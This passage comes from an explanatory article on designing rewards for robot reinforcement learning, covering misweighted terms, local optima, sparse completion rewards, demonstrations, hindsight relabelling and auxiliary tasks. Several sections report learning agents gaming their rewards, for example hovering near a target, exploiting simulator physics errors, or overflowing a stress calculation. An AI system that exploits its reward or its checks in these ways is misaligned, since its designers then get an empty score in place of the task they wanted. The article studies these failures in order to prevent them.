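$$B > 0.9\,(T - 30).$$

If the designer extends the time limit to 1,000 steps, the bonus has to exceed 873. Changing the limit can make a robot that used to finish the task hover instead, though the designer may not think of the limit as part of the reward.

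Discounting reduces the problem by making later hovering rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, 70 steps of hovering are worth about 45 at the moment the robot could finish, so it still gains more by hovering. With a factor of 0.95, they are worth about 17, so the robot finishes to collect the 20. Two engineers could train with the same reward and get opposite behaviour because their learning algorithms have different default discount factors.

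Raising the bonus is only one solution, and changing the other rules can work even if the bonus stays the same:

| Rule | Total for finishing | Total for hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, limit of 100 steps | 35 | 78 |
| Original reward, limit of 1,000 steps | 35 | 888 |
| Subtract 1 from the reward on every step | 5 | −22 |
| Continue the episode after success, with 1 per step in the target | 105 | 78 |

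Subtracting 1 from every step makes the reward for hovering slightly negative, so the robot does better by ending the episode. In this example it would finish even without a bonus, because finishing gives a total of −15 and hovering gives −22. However, the robot can also stop a per-step penalty by crashing early. Crashing no longer stops the penalty if the episode continues after a crash as well as after the task is finished. The guiding reward for Vasan and colleagues' reaching arm works this way.

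These figures are invented, but the CoastRunners boat had the same incentive, because crossing the finishing line would have ended its supply of green blocks. Popov and colleagues' robot arm behaved similarly. Under one version of the reward, it held on to the first brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. Stacking would probably have earned it more reward in the end, however, so the arm was stuck partway through the task rather than gaining by leaving it unfinished.

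### Terms with the wrong weights

A formula can measure all the right things and still produce the wrong behaviour if the designer gets the weights wrong. The classic case is a walking robot that stands still. In simplified form, its reward is

$$r = \phi(v_{\text{command}} - v) - c \times \text{effort},$$

where $\phi$ is the tracking function that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal. A robot that stands still makes almost no effort, so it avoids the penalty and loses only some of the tracking reward.

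How much tracking reward a robot loses by standing still depends on the commanded speed. It earns only 0.02 of a possible 1 when told to walk at 1 metre per second, but 0.70 when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second. If walking at either speed incurs penalties of 0.5 per step, a perfect walker earns 0.5 overall, so the robot does better to walk at the fast command and stand still at the slow one. Standing still is then the best response to the designer's weights, though she might mistake it for difficulty with slow walking. She has to bring the penalties below 0.3 to make slow walking worthwhile, but if she cuts them too far, the robot will have little reason to avoid jerky or wasteful movements.

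The test from the start of this section is especially useful here, because a robot may stand still even when the weights are right. Early in training, it moves clumsily, so it incurs heavy penalties for effort and abrupt actions, follows the command badly, and may fall. Standing still can then score better than anything else it has tried, even though skilled walking would score better still. The remedy is to help the robot through this clumsy phase, which may be why Seo and colleagues increased their penalties gradually as their humanoids learned to stay upright.

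Khandelwal and Gupta's tuning logs and the comparison in *SHOES* document this problem best. In both, reward terms for posture and movement hindered a four-legged robot. Neither source gives the total reward, penalties included, that a good walk would earn, so it is unclear how often the weights made standing still the best policy and how often they only made it hard for training to find a better one.

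Weights matter in manipulation too. Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, cite the Lego reward as an example of a formula whose five terms need thorough weighting. In its most detailed version, the arm earns:

- up to 0.125 per step for moving its fingers close to the first brick
- between 0.25 and 0.5 while it holds the brick, depending on how close the brick is to its place on top of the second one
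- 1 once the bricks are stacked.

Each stage of the stacking task gives a higher reward than the one before, so the arm always gains by moving on. If Popov and colleagues had set the reward for stacking to 0.4, the arm could have earned almost 0.5 by holding the brick just above its final position, and a perfect learner would never have let go of it.

### Traps on the way to the right behaviour

Sometimes the formula gives the intended behaviour the best score, but the robot's score has to get worse before it can improve. The robot's current behaviour is then a *local optimum*, meaning every small change worsens the score, although some larger change would improve it.

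Distance costs create local optima wherever something blocks the direct route. For example, suppose a robot is in front of a wall, with its goal 1 metre away on the other side, and each step costs the distance to the goal in metres. To get around the wall, the robot has to move away for 20 steps, until it is 2 metres from the goal, and then approach for 40 steps. Over 100 steps, staying at the wall costs 100. The detour costs about 30 on the way out, 40 on the way in and nothing after that, for a total of about 70.

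The formula correctly favours the detour by a clear margin. But when a robot learns by making small changes to its behaviour, every step away from the wall raises its cost unless it continues all the way round. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead also stays at the wall, because it compares a cost of 20 for staying with about 30 for the start of the detour. A drone that has to back out of a dead end faces a similar choice.

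Popov and colleagues' arm met a trap of this kind when it had to let go of the brick. Take a simple version of their reward that gives 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 per step once it is stacked, in an episode of 150 steps. Suppose the arm has lifted the brick by step 50, and letting go and stacking it takes 10 steps that earn no reward. Over the rest of the episode, the arm earns 25 if it keeps holding the brick and 90 if it stacks it.

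An untrained arm usually drops the brick. If it then earns no more reward in that episode, it must succeed in at least 28% of its attempts for letting go to be better on average than holding on. An arm that succeeds one time in ten averages a reward of 9 by trying and 25 by holding on, so a learner that follows its average results will try less and less often and eventually stop practising the one skill it lacks.

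In another failed version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to pick up the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The arm then got stuck, because correcting its grip would have meant putting the brick down, losing the grasping reward and starting again.

The same project provides clear evidence that a failure like this can come from the search rather than the formula. Popov and colleagues trained ten arms, with different random starting networks, on each of four rewards. With the stacking reward alone, the arms made no progress. Adding a reward for grasping taught them to grasp, but slowly. Adding another for reaching the brick made them learn to grasp much faster, but they still didn't stack. They learned to stack only when they were also rewarded for bringing the brick closer to its final position.

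The researchers then kept the rewards the same but changed where the episodes began. Some episodes now started with the brick already in the arm's grip, so the arm could practise stacking without first finding and lifting the brick. Some of the arms that received only the grasping and stacking rewards then learned the whole task, even from the normal starting position. The formula already gave stacking the highest reward, but before this change the arms had not succeeded often enough to learn the task.

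Designers can help a robot escape a local optimum by adding a reward that fills the gap, as Popov and colleagues did for the movement between grasping and stacking, but each new term could repeat one of the earlier mistakes. They can also keep the formula and give the robot better experience through different starting positions, demonstrations or more exploration. But better experience does not fix a wrong formula. If hovering earns 78 and finishing earns 35, a robot that starts next to the target will begin hovering sooner, because hovering still earns more.

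### Errors in the simulator

A robot can earn even a sensible reward in a physically impossible way if the simulator gets the physics wrong. After his falling creatures, Sims tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. This works well for slow movements, but Lehman and colleagues report that errors built up during fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

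An ideal spring shows where the extra energy comes from. In reality, a spring without friction keeps the same energy for ever. With the simplest form of the Euler method, its energy grows on every step by a factor of

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. If the product $\omega\,\Delta t$ is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% over 100 steps, which few people would notice. If the spring oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 170%. A creature that scores points for speed thus has good reason to twitch as fast as it can.

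Sims's jumpers evolved to exploit a different error, this one in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body struck each other in a certain way. After Sims fixed such errors, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and used longer time steps for them. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the error with a strong upward force, and these repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum robot size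 and changed how the time step was calculated.

A solution can have a low cost without doing what the designer intended, as Robert Feldt's work in 1997 shows. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored each solution partly by the stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated that the aircraft had come to rest with no stress.

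Like the falling creatures, these cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues and have the same limits as evidence. Krakovna and colleagues add the example of a simulated robot that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Their source is a 2019 video by Code Bullet, so this example is best treated as an anecdote.

These exploits would fail on a real robot, which cannot gain energy from a rounding error. Krakovna and colleagues argue that they still matter because they result from a designer's false assumption about the robot's surroundings, and designers also make false assumptions about the real world. A policy that depends on a simulator error can also waste a whole project if nobody notices before trying it on a real robot.

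Sparse costs can reward simulator errors too. A swimmer that gets free energy from an error would reach a finishing line sooner and so do well under a minimum-time cost. But a dense reward can make the error easier to find. When Sims's creatures twitched a little faster, they swam a little faster and scored a little higher, so evolution could approach the exploit in small steps. If the only signal had come at the finishing line, a creature would have had to cross it before twitching affected its score.

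## Signalling only task completion, with demonstrations as the guide

Many of the failures above began with something a designer had added to the reward to help the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues prefer to leave out such additions and use a cost that signals only when the task is done. The robot learns how to complete the task from demonstrations, which take much less engineering than a dense cost. The demonstrations can come from a clumsy human operator or a crude hand-tuned controller, provided they reach the goal without breaking any safety rules, because the robot then improves on them.

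A demonstration guides the robot but does not change how any behaviour is scored. If the demonstrator takes 34 steps to reach the goal and the robot finds a route that takes 22, the robot's cost is 22, no matter how much its route differs from the demonstrator's.

### How SAVED plans

The algorithm in Thananjeyan and colleagues' work, SAVED, is a form of model predictive control. To break the tie between plans that stop short of the goal, it adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the end of each plan. From the current state $x_t$, it looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that minimises

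$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} C(x_{t+i},u_{t+i}) + V(x_{t+H})\right],$$

where $C$ is the completion cost and $V$ is a value function that estimates how many more steps the robot will spend outside the goal.

SAVED learns both the value function and a model of how the robot moves. For each, it uses an *ensemble* of five neural networks trained on different random samples of the data. Each network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. The spread of the distribution reflects randomness in the robot's motion, and disagreement between the networks reflects a lack of data. SAVED first trains both ensembles on the demonstrations, which supply the values directly. The value counts the steps left to the goal, so a state 10 steps before the goal has a value of 10.

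Suppose the robot is 5 steps into a 34-step demonstration and plans 10 steps ahead. If it follows the demonstration, it has 29 steps left. Another plan takes a shortcut and in 10 steps reaches a state that the demonstrator reached at step 25, which is 9 steps from the goal. This plan takes 10 + 9 = 19 steps in total, so the controller chooses it.

The value estimate may be badly wrong in states the demonstrator never visited, and a planner that minimises cost will favour states where the estimate is too low. SAVED therefore keeps a *safe set* of states from which the robot or the demonstrator went on to complete the task. Every plan must end within a distance $\alpha$ of one of these states, but it can leave the safe set before then, which lets the robot find shortcuts.

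The designer can also forbid some states, such as those inside an obstacle. Since SAVED cannot predict the robot's motion exactly, it simulates each sequence of actions several times and applies a *chance constraint*, which limits how often the simulations may enter a forbidden state. A single violation rules out the sequence if the parameter $\beta$ is 1, while a $\beta$ of 0.8 allows violations in up to 20% of the simulations. SAVED also rejects a sequence if any of its simulations ends too far from the safe set.

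To find a good sequence, SAVED uses the *cross-entropy method*. It draws random sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the best ones and draws again. After a few rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence.

After each attempt, SAVED retrains both ensembles on the accumulated data. If the attempt succeeded, SAVED adds the states it visited to the safe set, so later plans can end on the new, faster route. It can also drop old states, because an improved policy may no longer be able to complete the task from them.

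### From simulated navigation to a surgical knot

Thananjeyan and colleagues first tested SAVED on four simulated navigation tasks. In each, a point mass subject to drag and random disturbances had to reach a small target from up to 100 units away. The first task had no obstacles. In the other three, an obstacle blocked the direct route, blocked it except for a narrow channel, or surrounded the target except for a narrow entrance. Each task had 50 or 100 demonstrations, with an average length of 68 to 78 steps.

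Three other algorithms received the same demonstrations and a completion signal. One was a planner with the same kind of dynamics model but no value function or safe set. The other two learned a policy without a dynamics model. One of these came from *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017), which used demonstrations to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks and reported learning about ten times faster with them than without.

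SAVED learned all four navigation tasks within the first 100 attempts and never hit an obstacle, while none of the three other algorithms completed any of the tasks in that time. The two model-free algorithms needed up to 10,000 attempts to reach comparable costs. Without the safe set, SAVED succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles.

A planner with a tuned distance cost still found better routes than SAVED in the open and channel tasks. On two simulated arm tasks, reaching a point and moving a block, SAVED learned fastest, but the model-free algorithms eventually achieved lower costs. The researchers had to automate the gripper in the block task because a distribution with a single peak cannot easily represent a choice between opening and closing.

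Poor demonstrations did little harm. In the open task, SAVED reached a cost below 30 within ten attempts whether the demonstrations averaged 78 steps or 118. With an obstacle in the way, 20 demonstrations were enough for consistent success, and 10 sometimes worked. The distance $\alpha$ needed more care, because the robot barely explored when it was too small and entered unsafe areas early in training when it was too large.

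The main physical test was to tie part of a surgical knot with the da Vinci research robot, whose cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. One arm had to wrap a thread around the other, which followed a script. The researchers provided 100 hand-coded demonstrations, which had some added noise and averaged 34 steps, and required the arm to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated path.

SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour. The two baselines succeeded in under 5%. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average and never more than 25.

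This is good evidence that a real robot can learn from a completion cost in an hour, but the cost specified only part of the task, which was to bring the arm within 1 cm of an end point. The arm looped around its partner because it had to stay close to the demonstrated path. The comparison also put the baseline planner at a disadvantage, since it had no value function and planned only 20 steps ahead, barely enough to reach the goal from the start. Neither baseline on the real robot used a dense cost, so the result does not show how well a dense cost would have worked.

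SAVED also assumes that every attempt starts from almost the same state and that the goal is fixed and known, which rules out many tasks. These assumptions suit repetitive work such as suturing or assembly, but a robot that tidies rooms faces a new arrangement each time. The safe set depends on measuring distances between states, which worked in these experiments because each state consisted of fewer than 17 numbers. A small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and a slight change in lighting can alter most of them. Planning with the cross-entropy method is also too slow for robots that must choose actions at a high frequency.

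### Keeping demonstrations in memory

An earlier method does no planning. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) builds on an algorithm that trains two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The critic can learn from anyone's actions, including a human's, so the researchers permanently keep demonstrations in the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the algorithm draws its training examples.

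The robot arm had to insert objects into sockets. It received a reward of 10 when the object was in place and 0 otherwise, so each demonstration contained only one reward. The critic values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so the final reward also raises the value of earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last action of a 25-step demonstration is worth 10, the one before it 9.9 and the first about 7.9. The arm can therefore learn to prefer states further along the demonstrated path before its first success.

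Two changes speed up learning. The algorithm replays an example more often if the critic predicted it badly or if it came from a demonstration. It also trains the critic on the rewards from several steps at once, so the final reward reaches earlier actions sooner.

The researchers simulated inserting a peg, a computer drive, a plastic clip and a cable. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each task, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. A simple distance reward had failed in their first experiments because the arm got stuck outside the socket and never explored the opening. So they wrote a two-stage dense reward that guided the object to the opening and then inside, and they had to tune its weights very carefully.

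With demonstrations, the arm learned almost as well from the sparse reward as from the dense one, and better than an arm with the dense reward but no demonstrations. It usually finished in a quarter to half the steps the demonstrator needed, while plain imitation did badly on every task. A single demonstration was enough for the simulated clip task. Vecerik and colleagues also tested clip insertion on a real arm, which again learned faster from demonstrations and a sparse reward than from the dense reward alone, though they report only two runs.

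### Corrections from a human operator

Demonstrations show what to do when everything goes well, but a robot in training keeps getting into situations that no demonstrator encountered. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added a human who watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns from camera images on real robots.

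The operator first controls the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes roughly five minutes. A success detector trained on these examples gives the robot a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The detector is usually more than 95% accurate on test data. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins training.

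HIL-SERL keeps one buffer for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. When the operator takes over, the corrective actions go into both buffers. The robot's actions before and after the correction go only into the experience buffer. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves, until the robot works alone.

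HIL-SERL was tested on tasks that included inserting memory cards into a computer, assembling an IKEA shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. It succeeded in every test trial, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%, although on most tasks they learned from the same number of attempts and a comparable amount of human correction. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Luo and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which rewards speed, whereas imitation training does not reward a policy for working faster than its demonstrator.

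On three tasks they also removed the human help, with these success rates:

| Task | Imitation | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without any human data, the robot learned nothing from the completion signal. Demonstrations alone were enough for the flip task, which takes about four seconds, but not for the dashboard task, where two arms must grip a part and line up several pins. Ten times the usual number of demonstrations didn't make up for the lack of corrections.

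In tasks that involved grasping, the researchers added a small penalty to the completion reward for each use of the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing. They also warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task themselves. When operators do this, the critic overestimates the value of the states where the robot got stuck, because attempts that passed through those states ended in success.

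Researchers have continued to build on this approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations per task, then collects corrections during practice. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several systems that use human help to fine-tune much larger policies.

### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

These larger policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot actions. Developers first train them on large collections of images, text and robot demonstrations, often covering many tasks and robots. They then *fine-tune* the models by continuing the training on a narrower set of data. Since 2025, several groups have added a round of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task.

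Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, did this in simulation. The model makes several attempts from the same starting state, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm then gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If one of the eight attempts in a group succeeds, its score is seven times the size of each failure's negative score. If all eight succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

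The value of a good starting policy follows from this. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$:

| Success rate | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 17.1% | 78% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 91.7% | 50% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one useful group, while at 17.1% most groups are useful from the start. A higher success rate makes an even larger difference in tasks with several steps. A policy that gets each of three steps right half the time completes the task in one attempt out of eight, compared with one in a billion for the randomly moving robot described earlier.

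Li and colleagues tested their model on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with many steps. After imitating one demonstration per task, the model succeeded 17.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.7%, higher than the 86.5% it reached by imitating the full set of demonstrations. The 17.1% is an average across tasks, so some tasks may have started with a much lower rate, making exploration harder.

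The researchers still had to encourage exploration. They discarded groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed and kept sampling until every group contained both, made the choice of actions more random, and let training raise the probability of unlikely actions more quickly. Each change improved the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points.

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) also uses a sparse success reward and credits the strong imitation phase with making this possible. Even after this strong start, learning was often unstable when the researchers froze the vision-language part of the model and trained only the part that produces actions. The success rate often rose, levelled off and then fell towards zero.

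### RECAP on real robots

A simulator can start eight attempts from the same state and judge them automatically, but a real robot can't. Amin and colleagues developed RECAP for their laundry and espresso robots. It learns from batches of recorded attempts, including old ones and human corrections.

The policy has already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, it first imitates demonstrations of that task. The robot then practises, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. RECAP uses these labels to train the value function described earlier, which estimates the negative of the number of steps left until success.

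RECAP uses this value function to judge individual actions. The *advantage* of an action is the reward over the next $N$ steps plus the value at the end of them, minus the value at the start:

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the prediction after 50 steps is 270, the advantage is −20. A single label at the end of an attempt that lasts several minutes thus becomes feedback on each part of it, without anyone writing a formula for folding a shirt.

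The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra text input that labels each action's advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is deployed, the researchers set the label to positive so that the policy produces the better kind of action. After each round of practice, they retrain both networks from their original pretrained versions, which prevents errors from building up over rounds.

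They measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. Three experiments ran for two rounds:

| Task | Practice in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and labelling |
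| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second. On espresso and a wider range of laundry, practice more than doubled the throughput the model had reached through imitation alone and roughly halved its failure rate. The espresso robot once ran for 13 hours. Only the wider laundry task, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, ended with a success rate below 90%.

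The collar experiment shows how a designer can correct behaviour without a dense cost. The robot often folded the shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted those attempts as failures. They didn't need a term for the collar's angle or a weight to balance it against speed, but someone still had to inspect the shirts. In the main tests, human raters judged several aspects of quality before an attempt counted as a success. Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same data, and RECAP had by far the highest throughput. They did not compare the completion reward with a dense one.

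*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes this kind of practice as the main way such models can outperform their human demonstrators. The results on speed in particular fit this view. Amin and colleagues note that human corrections can prevent large mistakes but do little for subtle qualities such as speed, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts intervene inconsistently.

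### The bias that demonstrations bring

Demonstrations do not change the reward, but they influence which behaviours the robot tries, so it may never discover a better behaviour that is very different from the teacher's.

Suppose all the demonstrations in SAVED's channel task go around the obstacle, and crossing the channel takes 20 steps. SAVED plans 15 steps ahead, so any plan that heads straight through ends in the middle of the channel, far from the safe set, and SAVED rejects it. The robot could extend the safe set by going a little way in, turning back and completing the task by the usual route, but that would take extra steps, so the planner's objective doesn't favor it. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that restricting how the path can improve makes the best solution hard to find here.

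The bias is stronger when an algorithm keeps pulling the policy back towards the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues tested one such method, DAPG, with 200 demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 8% of trials with the memory card and 18% with the dashboard, no better than imitation. HIL-SERL also keeps its demonstrations throughout training, but only as examples for the critic, so the robot can depart from them when it finds behaviour with a higher return.

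Large pretrained models have the same problem. Li and colleagues observe that these models tend to settle on a narrow set of solutions because their demonstrations are so alike. Reinforcement learning can sometimes find solutions outside that set. In one of their simulated tasks, the demonstrations taught the model to grasp a can and carry it to a pot, but after training with a reward only for success, it learned to push the can instead. RECAP relies mostly on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions, and Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable only when the policy already acts sensibly.

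Demonstrations also take work. According to the 2026 review, fine-tuning a vision-language-action model takes as little as 5 hours of data for a simple task and more than 100 for a complex two-armed task. Corrections require someone to watch the robot as it learns, and some movements are too fast to correct. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues had to rely on 30 demonstrations recorded in advance, because nobody could usefully take over during a whip stroke.

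## Learning from a completion signal without demonstrations

Several methods let a robot learn from a completion signal without demonstrations. The robot learns from its failed attempts, practises simpler skills, or starts close to the goal. The designer still has to supply some knowledge of the task, but uses most of it to shape what the robot experiences and puts very little in the reward.

### Turning failures into successes

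Suppose a robot has to push a box to a marked spot and leaves it 20 cm too far to the left. Under a completion reward, this attempt scores no better than one in which the robot never moved, even though the same push would have succeeded if the mark had been 20 cm further left. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this observation in an algorithm usually called HER. After each episode, HER stores the robot's experience twice, once with the intended goal and once with the goal the robot reached. It recalculates the rewards for the second copy, which then counts as a success.

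The swap is valid because the goal affects the rewards but not the physics, so the box would have moved the same way wherever the mark was. HER needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for another purpose, as the critics in the previous section did with demonstrations. The policy and the critic must also take the goal as an input, so that what they learn about one goal can help with another.

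Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate HER with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the program receives −1 per step until the row matches a random target. Say the row is 0000, the target is 1111, and the program flips the first bit, the third, the third again and then the second. It ends at 1100, having received −1 on every step. HER replays the episode with 1100 as the target. The last action now receives 0, so the program learns that flipping the second bit of 1000 reaches 1100. After many such examples, it can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target. The rule also works for 1111, even if the program has never reached it.

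Random exploration almost never succeeds on long rows. A row of 40 bits has about 1.1 trillion possible states, and an episode of 40 steps visits at most 40 new ones, so the first success would take about 27 billion episodes on average. Andrychowicz and colleagues used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It solved rows of up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. The 13-bit limit depends on the set-up. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), DQN without HER learned nothing on rows of only 8 bits, while DQN with HER succeeded.

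The main experiments used a simulated Fetch arm, which had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 per step until the object was close enough to its target. A standard actor-critic algorithm solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting new states produced some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the arm learned all three almost perfectly.

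The best version of HER relabelled each step with several new goals, which were positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Four or eight new goals per step worked best, and no other version came close to solving the sliding task. With more than eight, performance fell because the original goals made up too little of the data. On a real arm, a policy for lifting the box succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise added to its observations.

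They also tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and with these the arm failed every task, with or without HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push would move the box the wrong way and incur a penalty. These rewards were simple formulas. The much more elaborate Lego-stacking reward described earlier did teach an arm to stack.

### Goals that can stand in for one another

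Relabelling only helps if reaching one goal teaches the robot something about reaching another. It suits box pushing because pushing a box to one spot is much like pushing it to another. If a robot tries to fold a shirt and leaves it crumpled, HER could relabel the attempt as a success at reaching that crumpled state, but the robot would learn little about folding. Similarly, a robot that misses a socket with a plug learns to bring plugs near sockets but still has no experience of pushing one in.

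Hindsight experience replay (HER) requires the designer to supply a set of goals, a test of success for each, and a rule that finds a goal satisfied by any given state. This was easy for the Fetch arm, because each goal was a position and the rule returned the object's current position. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that HER helped even when only one goal mattered, but that the arm learned faster when it trained on many.

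A robot also has to reach a useful variety of goals by itself. An arm that cannot yet grasp a box only achieves goals on the table, so it learns nothing about lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues solved this by starting half of the lifting episodes from a recorded state in which the arm already held the box. They later found that the recorded state was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

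Manela's (2020) master's thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Feedback*, identifies three weaknesses of HER and proposes a remedy for each. HER picks replacement goals at random, without considering which would teach the robot most, so Manela gives preference to instructive goals. HER can also bias what the robot learns by producing misleading examples. If the arm never touches the box, the box's final position is also its starting position, so after relabelling every action looks like a success. Manela adds a filter to remove such examples. Finally, HER cannot handle tasks made of successive steps, such as picking up a ball and throwing it, so Manela uses a sequence of lessons for these tasks. The thesis reports large improvements over HER in three simulated settings.

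### Practising simpler skills

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) train a robot on multi-step tasks by having it also practise simple auxiliary tasks, such as touching something, moving a block, or bringing two blocks close together in the camera image. They call the method scheduled auxiliary control, or SAC-X. The main task keeps its completion reward, and each auxiliary task has its own policy and its own sparse reward, which the robot's sensors can supply.

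A scheduler decides which policy controls the robot. In the simulated experiments, it chose twice per 18-second episode, so the arm might spend nine seconds moving a block around and the next nine trying to stack it. Every policy learns from all of this experience, whichever policy was in control. When the block-moving policy leaves the hand next to a block, the lifting policy can start from there and is more likely to earn its first reward.

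The Lego-stacking arm could learn to hold the brick instead of stacking it. SAC-X avoids this problem by keeping the rewards for each task separate, so holding a block earns the stacking policy nothing. A poorly chosen practice task can waste the robot's time, but it does not change which behaviour scores best on the main task.

In simulation, a Kinova Jaco arm had to stack one block on another. It earned the main reward only when the smaller block was touching other objects but neither the robot nor the ground. A scheduler that chose at random which task's policy controlled the arm was enough for it to learn stacking reliably. This took about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or more than five weeks of simulated time in total. A learned scheduler, which favoured choices that had recently led to more main-task reward, was faster. A standard algorithm without the extra tasks never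 learned to stack. Riedmiller and colleagues also tested a version that trained all the policies but always let the stacking policy control the arm. It learned late and less reliably, which suggests that the robot has to carry out the simple tasks as well as learn policies for them.

The harder test was to open a box and put two blocks inside. Only the version with the learned scheduler succeeded, while the one with random scheduling put in just one block. On a real arm, SAC-X learned to lift a block in about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 trials. To make this practical, the researchers had the policy output four numbers that controlled the hand directly, instead of the speeds of nine joints.

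The designer supplies the list of practice tasks. Many of these carry over to new problems. The same list worked when the arm had to stack a banana-shaped object, where a hand-written dense reward would have needed retuning. But some design choices relied on knowledge of the task. For the box, Riedmiller and colleagues added a practice task of holding each block above and close to the box, and the real arm had a reward for being near the block. *What, not how* (2020) later applied SAC-X to an insertion task, and notes that a real robot can easily provide several simple rewards of this kind.

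### Starting close to the goal

The designer can also change where episodes begin. An arm could learn to stack Lego bricks from a sparser reward when some episodes began with the brick already in its grip. The HER experiments used a recorded grasp for the same purpose.

The three-step task from earlier, in which random motion gets each step right once in 1,000 tries, shows how much time this can save. If a third of the episodes start at the beginning, a third after the first step and a third after the second, the robot needs only one lucky step to succeed from the latest start, which takes about 3,000 episodes on average. Once it has mastered that step, it needs only one lucky step to succeed from the middle start, and then only one from the beginning. Waiting for all three lucky steps takes about 9,000 episodes, or a day and a half at 15 seconds each, compared with 475 years. The robot also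 needs time to master each step after its first success, but each added step no longer multiplies the wait by 1,000.

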